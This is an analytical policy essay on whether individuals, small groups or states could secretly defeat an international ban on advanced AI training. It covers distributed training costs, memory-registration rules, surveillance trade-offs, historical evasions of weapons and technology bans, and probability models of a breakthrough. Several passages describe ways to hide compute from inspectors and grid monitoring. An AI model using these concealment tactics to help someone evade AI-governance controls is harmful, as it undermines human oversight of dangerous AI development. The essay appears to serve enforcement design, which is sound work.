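|---|---|---|---|
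| 10^24, the treaty's ceiling | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3.3 × 10^24, like DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, like Llama 3.1 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Big runs become very wasteful because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and combining hundreds of them loses much of what each has learned. Memory also limits the model's size, since the simplest version of the method needs room for a whole copy at every site. The evader ends up training a model that is too small on far too much text. In the last row, $3.8 billion buys a model about as good as one from an ordinary run the size of GPT-4's.

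The upper rows are fairly reliable. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the first target is only about twice that size. The last target is about 200 times that size, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty at that scale.

Distributed training therefore makes a modest difference for a small actor. A secret group with $3 million could exceed the treaty's ceiling but couldn't match DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model that anyone can download. A rich company or a government could get much further.

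The draft treaty already banned this, but inspectors who found one site might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger project. The original draft also required sites to register only above a certain computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s and train a much larger model.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an amendment that would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, the amount that 16 H100s have. Rahman calculates that this would cut the largest model an unregistered site could train by itself from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

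MIRI wrote in April that the change would nearly double an evader's costs. A month later, Rahman's paper estimated an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP, from $31 million to about $46 million. Someone who can raise $31 million can probably raise $46 million. The increase in sites from 34 to about 170 may matter more, since it means many more rooms, deliveries and technicians.

MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. This is convincing for the largest runs, but much less so for a run with two or seven sites, which a handful of trusted people could look after. The memory limit doesn't affect the cheapest run in the table, because each of its two sites has 16 H100s, whose combined memory is exactly what the rule allows.

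The limit does make it harder to run large open models. Sixteen H200s could have held Kimi K3.1 Pro comfortably, but the new rule requires anyone with more than nine to register them. Even when compressed, Kimi no longer fits in the chip memory of an unregistered cluster, though Amazon's Ergo still does.

Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and a register of chips with location checks as highly effective against non-state evaders. But the evader in that analysis is a well-funded developer with many sites and a large staff, so the ratings are little evidence of how well these measures would work against one person with one rack.

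### Why is forbidden research harder to verify than forbidden hardware?

A rule about hardware is easy to apply once inspectors have access to a cluster, because they can check whether it exceeds the limit. Research is harder to judge, because whether it is forbidden depends on where it might lead. The draft would allow medical AI, for example, but a better way to train a model that reads X-rays might also improve a chatbot, and honest experts could disagree about whether that research is allowed. Scher admits that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

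Inspectors taking measurements inside a data centre have a reasonable chance of telling training from the running of a finished model, because with the methods of 2025 training requires much faster links between chips. It is much harder for them to tell a forbidden experiment from a permitted one when both are small training runs.

Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because its only inputs with a noticeable physical presence are chips and data centres, and it needs few of them. A finished idea needs neither, since it may be a few lines of code that somebody can remember and type out again.

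Governments would find it especially hard to reassure each other. Carlsmith points out that the United States might be confident that China wasn't building new data centres, but could hardly be as confident that no secret team was working on algorithms with chips that had escaped monitoring. The same uncertainty applies to private groups everywhere, because a search that finds nothing may have missed the research.

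AI could make the problem worse. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project will need only chips. That would make enforcement easier in one respect, since few people would object to intensive monitoring of software, but inspectors can monitor the software only on chips they know about.

Serious researchers eventually want more hardware to test their ideas at scale, which makes them easier to find. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

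The treaty's drafters don't expect perfect enforcement. After corresponding with them, Rahman assumed that methods would still improve by 50% a year under the ban, instead of threefold. By the catch-up formula, 16 H100s would then need 17 years to close a 1,000-fold gap, instead of 6.3. That delay would be valuable, but the drafters want a ban that can last for decades.

Every country would also set up a secure way for researchers to report a forbidden method they discover by accident. This may do more good than many of the inspections, because someone who has a safe place to report a breakthrough is less likely to post it online and ask what other people think.

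### The price of closer watching

If dangerous AI ever fits on a home computer, inspecting data centres won't be enough. Governments would have to either abandon the ban or monitor what people do on their own machines. Scher and colleagues reject the second option. They are unsure whether monitoring consumer computers is possible, and consider it "certainly not morally desirable".

False alarms alone would make closer watching unpleasant. If software checked a billion home computers and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 each year, the police would have 100,000 innocent owners to investigate annually. People who experiment with programming would be far more likely than others to be flagged.

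Carlsmith concludes that being highly confident that nobody anywhere was running an illicit project would require surveillance that "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself", even if AI systems did the watching in ways that protected privacy. He finds this much scarier than monitoring large data centres, which already worries him somewhat. One of his main concerns about international restrictions on AI is that they could concentrate power, because no neutral body has authority over governments to make sure they use the restrictions only for their original purpose.

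Bostrom described the extreme case in his paper on the vulnerable world. In his "high-tech panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for signs that someone is preparing a catastrophe, and officers check anything suspicious. He presents it as a way civilisation might survive an invention like his easy nukes, but doesn't claim that building it would be a good idea overall. He recognises that the same system could keep a tyrant in power indefinitely.

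Closer watching would also work less well for AI than for bombs or germs. Laboratory equipment is recognisable on camera, but someone inventing a new training method looks like anyone else typing. The monitoring software would have to predict from the code what it could lead to, so it would need to be very good at AI research. Every government would then be running a system with the skills that the ban was supposed to keep from spreading.

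Even much milder measures can go wrong. Scher warns that governments could use checks on researchers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. A dictator could, for example, cite the international treaty to justify arresting a dissident computer scientist. Scher also warns that well-meaning officials could do damage by applying the rules badly.

Scher and colleagues reply that tyranny is more likely without a ban. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that does what it is told, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. This is a reasonable defence of their own treaty, which tracks large clusters and a limited number of researchers and leaves home computers alone. But it does little to justify watching everybody, because permanent state surveillance could also give a few people control over everyone else.

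### Ways to avoid monitoring home computers

MIRI proposes slowing research so that home computers never become powerful enough to worry about. Governments would have to watch thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, which is unpleasant for the specialists but much less intrusive than watching a billion households. The plan fails if Byrnes is right that a gaming card is already powerful enough and only the idea is missing.

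**Limits on publication** would take few resources, so they are a good place to start. Researchers in sensitive areas would have to show their results to a reviewer before publishing them, and hidden groups would lose their free supply of new papers. American law already treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody creates it. Courts have not settled whether that rule is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide.

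The burden would fall mostly on honest researchers. Computer scientists often share code publicly as they write it, and those in sensitive areas would have to stop. Reviewers would block some harmless papers and delay others, perhaps including work on making AI safe. They would also collect the most dangerous ideas in one office, making it an attractive target for spies. And the rule wouldn't stop someone from skipping review and posting anonymously.

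**Halting improvements to chips** would help more than it seems to. The draft already bans research into faster or more efficient AI chips, and Scher and colleagues say members might later have to restrict research into consumer hardware too. How much time this would gain depends on how fast methods improve.

| Methods improve each year by | Wait for a gaming card if cards improve 30% a year | Wait if cards stop improving |
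|---|---|---|
| 3× | 8 years | 10 years |
| 1.5× | 17 years | 28 years |

The catch-up formula gives these waits for a training run the size of Grok 4's. At the current pace of research, freezing gaming cards would add only two years. If the ban had already slowed research to the rate Rahman assumed, the freeze would add 11 years, because hardware would then account for a much larger share of the remaining progress.

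A freeze on consumer chips would annoy far more people than a freeze on AI chips. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that stopping production of specialised AI chips would be simple and would hardly affect ordinary electronics, since few companies make them and they are easy to tell apart from phone chips. But gamers, film studios, engineers and scientists all use gaming cards, and a freeze on those would leave them with cards no better than the ones sold when it began.

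**Privacy-preserving hardware** would make it possible to verify that a chip was being used within the rules without revealing what its owner was doing. In one design, a secure processor sits next to the AI chip inside a case that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the job its owner had declared, or control which other chips it could connect to. A related idea is to time a chip's response to a signal from a server at a known location. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

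In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version of the secure processor could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues weren't aware of significant progress towards such mechanisms, and thought developing good ones would take another two to five years. The location check would also fail if someone extracted the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself.

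Another option is a chip that runs only approved programs. Phones and games consoles already work roughly like this, and most owners don't mind, but those who do can buy an ordinary computer instead. A law that took away this choice would be a much bigger restriction. Scher also says that the closest technical precedent, copy protection on films and music, has a poor track record.

Somebody would also have to decide which programs to approve. An official with the power to stop an illegal training run on a private computer could also block an encrypted messaging app, so the safeguards would have to cover the approvers as well as the chips. New hardware would reach small actors slowly in any case. A government can require factories to build the mechanism into every new card, but the people it most wants to reach are the least likely to turn in their old cards, which would keep working until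 they broke.

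## What did small groups and secret programmes achieve under earlier bans?

Nobody has tried to enforce an AI ban, so nobody knows how well the proposed monitoring would work. But governments have restricted other technologies, and some people evaded the restrictions. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on gases that damage the ozone layer as precedents for restricting AI, but admits that they don't make it look easy.

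Six cases are more useful for judging small actors, because in each one somebody did, or announced plans to do, something that governments had banned or restricted. The cases differ in whether the work needed rare materials or many people, whether the knowledge was already public, and whether others could freely copy one success.

### Money was no substitute for skill

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect that began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, two dozen properties and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. It was much larger than a small actor, although only about a dozen members of the leader's inner circle carried out its attacks.

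From 1990 the sect repeatedly tried to use biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows it never made anyone ill. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for which the American think tank CNAS interviewed imprisoned members. Bleek stresses that the sect lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by working beside someone who already has it. The head of the programme had done doctoral work on viruses but had no such experience with bacteria. The leaders also ignored bad results, and spread one product from trucks even though it had had no effect on mice. Shoko Asahara, the sect's founder, eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

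Although the sect failed for five years with one kind of weapon, it did manage to make another, the nerve agent sarin. Its members released some on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

The police had come close to discovering the sect's weapons work earlier. In 1990 they arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The sect expected a raid and dismantled its facilities, so its biological work didn't pick up again until 1992. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. The police took samples that contained evidence of the weapons work, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

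Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, had the skills that Aum lacked. He worked for a European company that helped build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. According to the BBC's *AQ Khan*, he copied the most advanced designs and returned to Pakistan. He then built a network, mostly of European businessmen, to supply Pakistan with parts, and later used it to sell nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

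Libya's order was the biggest. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes a plant with 10,000 centrifuges and about a million parts, many of which came from a factory in Malaysia. Khan's network also supplied a weapon design. The CIA believed he had charged $100 million, but the Libyans thought the price was $200 million. Much of what they bought was barely unpacked, perhaps because the country lacked the expertise to use it. In October 2003 American and Italian authorities took five containers of centrifuge parts off a ship bound for Tripoli, and Libya renounced its weapons programmes two months later.

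By then Western intelligence services had informers inside the network, but Khan had been supplying customers since the late 1980s. Iran, which began with his drawings and samples, has since developed at least ten centrifuge models. North Korea received about two dozen machines around 2000 and seemed to have about 2,000 running ten years later. Specialists still disagree about how much Khan's help contributed to either country's programme. A government needed many years to produce enriched uranium using drawings that one employee could carry home.

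### Secrets that many people kept

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and began a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at about the same time. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who call the programme the largest of its kind that any nation has run. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The Federation gives one estimate of 25,000 to 32,000 staff, plus about 10,000 in military laboratories, and another of more than 40,000 at 47 or more sites.

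The convention had no inspectors. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". The full extent of the violation emerged only after two senior insiders, Vladimir Pasechnik and Kanatjan Alibekov, defected (Chas 2022). Pasechnik left in October 1989, 17 years after the convention was signed.

The Soviet case weakens the argument for relying on whistleblowers. In the earlier illustration, each member of a secret project had a 3% chance of reporting it in any year. If only 1,000 of the Soviet staff understood what they were working on, about 30 of them would have told outsiders in the first year at that rate. The true rate must have been far lower, presumably because the state could control who left the country and punish people who talked.

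A private group can't do that, but people may keep quiet without threats. In June 2016 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, secretly set up a team to edit the genes of human embryos and produce babies resistant to HIV. According to the official investigation quoted in *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021), he forged ethics papers and recruited eight couples. Chinese guidelines ruled out implanting edited embryos but weren't legally binding. One of the women had twin girls in 2018, and a third child followed. Neither twin had the exact mutation he wanted.

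The gene-editing tool, CRISPR, was already in use around the world, so the work didn't depend on secret knowledge. He Jiankui wasn't very secretive either. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that his publicist counted about 60 people outside the project who knew or suspected what he was doing. Several objected in private, including the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who wrote that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". But the project stayed out of the news until November 2018, when the reporter Antonio Regalado found descriptions of it that He Jiankui had posted in an official Chinese registry of clinical trials.

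If each of the 60 had had a 3% chance of exposing the project in a year, there would have been an 84% chance that at least one of them did. Perhaps more would have spoken up if they had been sure that he was breaking the law, or had known whom to tell. The rewards and protected reporting channels in MIRI's plans might encourage people to report. But many of the 60 were friends, advisers or business contacts, and a secret AI group would probably confide in the same sort of people.

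No routine inspection uncovered any of these four projects, though only Khan's nuclear network faced an international inspection system. An attack revealed Aum's project, and an online form revealed He Jiankui's. Insiders did the most to expose the Soviet programme and Khan's network.

### Encryption spread anyway

For most of the twentieth century, governments had strong encryption almost to themselves. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, describe how the United States tried to slow the spread of encryption. Americans could use any encryption at home, but the government classed encryption software as a munition, and in the early 1990s it usually refused permission to export products with keys longer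 than 40 bits.

In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann sent his encryption program, PGP, to a couple of friends, and the next day it was on the internet. Volunteers helped him improve it, and by September 1992 there was a much stronger version in ten foreign languages. The US government investigated him for about three years and gave up in early 1996. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) recalls that the investigation made the program more popular. A former employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US, later told him the agency had particularly feared that people would read PGP's source code and learn to write similar software.

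The rules were also hard to apply sensibly. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing code from it. The department allowed the book but put strict controls on the disk. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* that by 1996 critics were calling the law unenforceable because the technology already circulated worldwide. A 1999 survey found more than 500 companies making or selling encryption products in nearly 70 countries outside the US. That September the White House lifted almost all the restrictions on retail products.

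The controls did cause some delay. Companies such as Apple and Microsoft often had to leave strong encryption out of the products they sold abroad, so many ordinary users went without it for years, though anyone who really wanted it could download PGP. That was a partial success for the American government, but a similar result would be a failure for an AI ban, which has to stop the few people who really want the forbidden method.

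In some ways, though, encryption is too pessimistic a comparison for a worldwide AI ban. One country wrote the encryption rules, and its own companies fought them because they were losing foreign sales. A 1998 study projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. Most of PGP's users were also doing nothing illegal, whereas anyone who downloaded and used a forbidden AI method under a worldwide ban would be breaking the law wherever they were.

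### Why has nobody cloned a person?

After scientists in Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many governments rushed to ban human cloning, and several people promised to do it. Among them were the Raëlians, a religious group who said that aliens had instructed them to clone humans. American regulators stopped work at their laboratory in West Virginia, so their company, Clonaid, moved to the Bahamas. It eventually claimed to have produced 14 cloned children but never allowed independent tests. Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* notes that the first of these claims is widely regarded as a hoax, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning* states that human reproductive cloning "has never been done".

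The technical obstacles have since shrunk. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, notes that scientists have been able to clone human embryos since 2013, though none is known to have implanted one. In 2018 a Chinese team reported that about 80 cloned monkey embryos had led to six pregnancies and two live births. That is a poor success rate, but a determined billionaire could pay for many attempts. Many countries have never banned human cloning, so those attempts might be legal.

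Greely calls the lack of attempts "a real mystery". He suggests that gene editing may have drawn attention away from cloning, and that He Jiankui's prison sentence may have frightened some ambitious scientists. Medical researchers also have less reason to clone embryos, because they can now turn ordinary skin cells into something like embryonic stem cells.

If people also refrained from cloning where there was no ban, the bans can't explain much of the restraint. Probably few people wanted a clone badly enough to accept the cost, the failed pregnancies and the disgrace. Advanced AI is far more attractive. Scher makes a similar point about the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging gases. The market for those gases was around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. The two figures measure slightly different things, but far more money is at stake in AI. Scher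 does see one reason for restraint, which is that a superintelligence nobody could control would kill its makers too, but this would deter only people who believed it.

### Where does AI fit?

The table compares the six cases with AI. Its last row assumes a breakthrough that lets a few ordinary chips do the work of a data centre.

| Case | Rare materials? | Public knowledge? | Many people? | Could others freely copy one success? |
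|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Some | Partly, but not the practical skill | About a dozen leaders, with helpers | No |
| Soviet biological programme | Yes | Partly | Tens of thousands | No |
| Khan network | Yes | No, Khan copied company designs | Suppliers in several countries | The drawings, but not the plants |
| Gene-edited babies | Human embryos | Yes | A small team | The method, but not the result |
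| Strong encryption | No | Yes | One person wrote PGP | Yes |
| Human cloning | Human eggs | Yes | A specialist laboratory | Nobody has succeeded |
| Leading AI models today | Thousands of chips | Largely | Hundreds | Yes, if the weights get out |
| AI after a very large breakthrough | No | Yes, once somebody publishes | A few | Yes |

Controls worked better when using a technology took more than information. Information escaped in at least three of these cases, and nobody got it back. Khan took the centrifuge drawings, and Zimmermann released PGP. The Soviet programme appears to have learned from weapons documents that the US declassified in the 1970s. The US reclassified many such documents in 2001, but it couldn't recall reports that had circulated fairly freely for decades. The documents and drawings were of little use without laboratories or factories, while PGP ran on ordinary computers.

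Training a leading AI model has so far required industrial hardware, as enriching uranium does, but the finished model can be copied as easily as the encryption program PGP. A breakthrough that made training possible on a few chips would put AI in the same position as encryption, but a smaller one might not. If someone published a method that cut the requirement from 100,000 chips to 1,000, it would spread as fast as PGP did, but most people who downloaded it would lack the chips to use it, much as Libya was unable to use its crated centrifuge parts.

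Aum's failures are only limited evidence that a small AI group would fail. The sect had trouble learning from its mistakes, partly because its experiments were slow, messy and dangerous to the people doing them. A researcher training a small model gets a score within minutes and can safely try again. The researcher can also get some practical know-how from AI models, while Aum had nobody to teach it such skills. But a small AI group could still get stuck when it tried to scale up.

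The encryption case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Zimmermann used public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman had published 15 years earlier. He Jiankui used a well-known tool, and Khan copied other people's designs. Of these projects, only the Soviet programme did a lot of original science in secret, and by one estimate it had 9,000 scientists. So these cases show how discoveries spread under a ban, but they include no clear example of a small group secretly making a major one. That may be because it's very hard, or just because few small groups have tried.

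### Why the record could mislead

Six cases are far too few to support a reliable rule, and people remember them because something dramatic happened. Hundreds of other groups may have considered a forbidden project and given up, and historians will never hear of most of them. Leaving those groups out of the sample makes small actors look more dangerous than they are.

Violations that were never discovered are also missing from the record, which makes bans look more effective than they are. If Pasechnik and Alibekov had not defected, the Biological Weapons Convention might still have a good reputation. Even now, outsiders can't enter the Soviet programme's most important sites, and Russia's official position is that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme. Parents who secretly had a cloned child would likewise have good reasons to keep it secret.

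The absence of cloned babies is only modest evidence that a ban could hold for several decades, because it could be partly luck. Scientists have been able to clone human embryos for about 13 years. Even if the chance of someone producing a cloned baby had been 20% in each of those years, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none (0.8^13).

The results also depend heavily on what counts as success. Most of these restrictions limited the damage. Aum never made a working biological weapon, Libya never built a bomb, and as far as anyone knows only three gene-edited children came from He Jiankui's experiment. But a single violation could be enough to defeat an AI ban. If one violation counts as failure, the rules failed in five of the six cases, and in the sixth it isn't clear that anyone seriously tried to break them.

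No earlier ban had to meet that standard, so governments could learn from each failure. China imprisoned He Jiankui after his experiment, and other countries have kept tightening their laws. In July 2026, nearly eight years after the twins were born, Japan's parliament passed a law to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). An AI ban could improve in the same way after a failure that people survived, such as the publication of a method that still needed a large data centre.

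## How large is the threat from small actors compared with states?

Most people who have planned for a ban, including Scher and colleagues, worry more about states than about small actors. The main reason is that a government could immediately use a method that still needed a large data centre, whereas five people with a rack of chips could not.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, reached a similar ranking while working on a different plan. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China jointly control AI chips and gradually raise a shared ceiling on what anyone may build, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, ranks the dangers of going slowly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He puts the collapse of the agreement first and a government that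 hides some of its chips second. Small actors come third, as a problem for later decades, when steady improvements in chips and methods will have made university-grade hardware enough to train a dangerous AI and "anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers".

Carlsmith gives another reason to consider states the larger threat. Governments already ban some research, such as work on chemical and biological weapons, and he thinks such bans strongly deter people when governments seriously enforce them. He would consider restricting AI significantly easier if it only required committed governments to police their own territory. It is harder for rival countries to check on each other. Small actors are mostly a problem of domestic policing, which is the easier task, at least in countries with competent police.

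These rankings all assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. If Byrnes is right that a few chips are enough, small actors could move to the top.

### What each actor has

A hundred groups with a full legal cluster each would have 1,600 H100s between them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 400 times as many, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Many of those chips presumably went to companies, but a government that wanted to cheat on the ban would know where to look for them.

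Other estimates of what a state could hide are similar. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project estimates that a well-run Chinese effort, started a year before a deal, could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of discovery. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

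States can also pay for hiding places that nobody else would consider. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines placing a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. The main difficulty is maintenance, since the hardware needs frequent repairs by hand during large training runs. This makes sense only for a government that cares more about concealment than about money or speed.

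The entries in the table below are rough judgements.

| Actor | Hardware (H100-equivalents) | Talent | Secrecy | Likely motive | Exposure to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A gaming card, up to 16 | One person, helped by AI models | Very good | Curiosity, fame or ideology | Prison, if caught |
| Clandestine group | 16 to 100 | A few people, seldom leading experts | Good | Money, ideology or a belief that it is safe | Prison, if caught |
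| Small group sheltered by a state | Hundreds or thousands | A few experts, perhaps from AI companies | Good at home, weaker against foreign spies | Its own aims and its host's | Low, unless members travel |
| Covert state programme | Tens of thousands to over a million | Hundreds of people | Difficult | Military advantage or fear of rivals | Sanctions, sabotage or attack |
| Country outside the ban | Whatever it had when sales stopped | Varies, and it can recruit abroad | Unnecessary | Power or profit | The same, but less if it has nuclear weapons |

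Secrecy is the small group's biggest advantage, but monitoring electricity use may expose more than Scher and colleagues assumed. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts including servers and cooling, as much as 20 American households. That would be obvious on a home's electricity meter, and it would still look odd in an office because the chips run all night. Sacramento's electricity company has reported customers to the police for averaging more than 3.8 kilowatts. A Canadian company, BC Hydro, cut power theft by over 80% among cannabis growers, whose sites used roughly as much electricity as a legal cluster.

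A small group could keep the electricity company from noticing its chips by renting space in a building that uses at least five times as much power as they do. Even if the company noticed, owning 16 chips would be legal. A single gaming card would not stand out. By contrast, Parshall estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years would take about 20,000 H100s, and that only around fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to hide them.

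### Who would want to break the ban?

A government has reasons to comply that a small group may lack. Carlsmith imagines two rival countries. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A government that believed these numbers would race if its rival was racing. But if the rival held back, racing would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so holding back could easily be the better choice even for a selfish government.

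In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government that understood the danger would want to build superintelligence, because its leaders would die too. They concede that a leader who believed they had a 95% chance of gaining great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try.

Diplomats can try to persuade or threaten each of the world's 200 or so governments, but they can't negotiate with a group they don't know exists. The people who carry on in secret will also tend to be the least worried. If a thousand capable researchers considered breaking the ban and 990 decided it was too dangerous, the risk would depend on the other ten.

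But punishment is easier to apply to small groups. Police can arrest five people without starting a war. Against a country, MIRI proposes sanctions first, then cyberattacks, then seizing or disabling the hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military force as a last resort, and mention the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. MIRI also cites the severe sanctions on North Korea, though that country got nuclear weapons anyway. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be far more dangerous than bombing one elsewhere.

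### A small group with a state behind it

A government that didn't want to run a forbidden project itself could let a small group do it on its territory, supply the group with chips and electricity, and claim to know nothing if anyone found out.

Shelter would let a group use far more hardware. With 1,000 H100s, it could reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, compared with two years on a legal cluster of 16 chips. A run the size of Grok 4's would still take 16 years with today's methods, so the group would need a breakthrough, but a much smaller one than a group with a legal cluster would need. It could also test its ideas at a more realistic scale.

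The host could offer jobs to experts from countries inside the ban. MIRI considers this a serious danger because relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of emigrants could help a lot. It also worries that member countries would move banned work to non-members. The draft treaty therefore forbids people from member countries to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. Researchers who broke this rule abroad would risk arrest, and those who stayed could get paid work on safer topics. These measures would probably deter people who hope to return home more than people who have left for good.

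Small actors can also help states. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project points out that algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to covert projects. A covert state programme may have plenty of chips but lack a good enough method. If an unknown researcher then published one, it would be hard to say whether the researcher or the state had defeated the ban.

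### How likely is it that at least one group succeeds?

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 small groups work in secret for ten years, and that each has the same chance, p, of success every year, whatever happens to the others. Together they have 1,000 yearly chances, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^1000

| Each group's chance per year | Average wait for one group | Chance of at least one success in ten years |
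|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 63% |

Any single group in the last row would almost certainly fail, but the ban would probably still not hold. Nobody could tell which row a group belonged in just by looking at it.

By the same calculation, three covert state programmes, each with a 1% chance of success a year, would have a 26% chance of at least one success in ten years. A hundred small groups would match that if each had a 0.03% chance a year. So with these numbers of actors, states are the bigger threat if each state programme is more than about 33 times as likely to succeed as each small group. That seems plausible for today's kind of AI, since even a modest state programme with 10,000 chips would have over 600 times the hardware of a legal cluster. It would be much less plausible for a method that ran well on one computer.

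The model's weakest assumption is that the groups succeed or fail independently. If dangerous AI needs a data centre, all 100 groups will fail. If it needs only a few chips and a fairly obvious idea, several may succeed at about the same time.

Suppose there is only a 10% probability that the task is possible on small hardware, and that each group has a 1% chance of success a year if it is possible and none otherwise. The average chance is still 0.1% a year, but the probability of at least one success in ten years falls from 63% to 10%, because the outcome now depends almost entirely on whether the task is possible.

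Policing is also less useful in this version. In the independent model, stopping 90 of the 100 groups before they start cuts the chance of a success from 63% to about 10%. In the second version, it cuts the chance only from 10% to 6%, because if the task is possible, the ten remaining groups still have a good chance of succeeding. Slowing research so that the task doesn't become possible would do more good in that case than finding a few more groups.

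The chance of success would also rise over time. As methods improve, a run needs less hardware, so more groups could attempt one and each attempt would be more likely to work. In the next table, 100 groups each start with a 0.001% chance of success per year, and that chance grows.

| Yearly growth in each group's chance | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
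| 1.5-fold | 1.3% | 11% | Over 99% |
| 2-fold | 3% | 64% | Nearly certain |

The middle row is based on the 50% annual improvement in methods that Rahman assumed under a ban, and on the assumption that each group's chance grows at the same rate. The chance could instead stay at practically zero for 15 years and then jump when the hardware requirement dropped below 16 chips. Either way, a ban with an excellent record in its first five years could still fail later.

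### What have experts forecast?

No one seems to have published a survey of experts on how likely a small group is to defeat a ban. The AI Futures Project's estimate of hidden chips is about a state. Greenblatt gives a 3% chance of a sudden breakthrough by a small team, but assumes that governments aren't holding back the bigger projects.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, recently asked 350 foreign policy experts who would be able to build frontier AI by 2035 and who would govern it. More than 80% expected governance to be fragmented, and they saw an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules. The results are relevant to whether anyone will adopt a ban, but provide little evidence about whether a small actor's breakthrough could defeat one.

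In the other survey, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave a 70% chance. The question didn't assume a ban, and an event of that size could happen without superintelligence.

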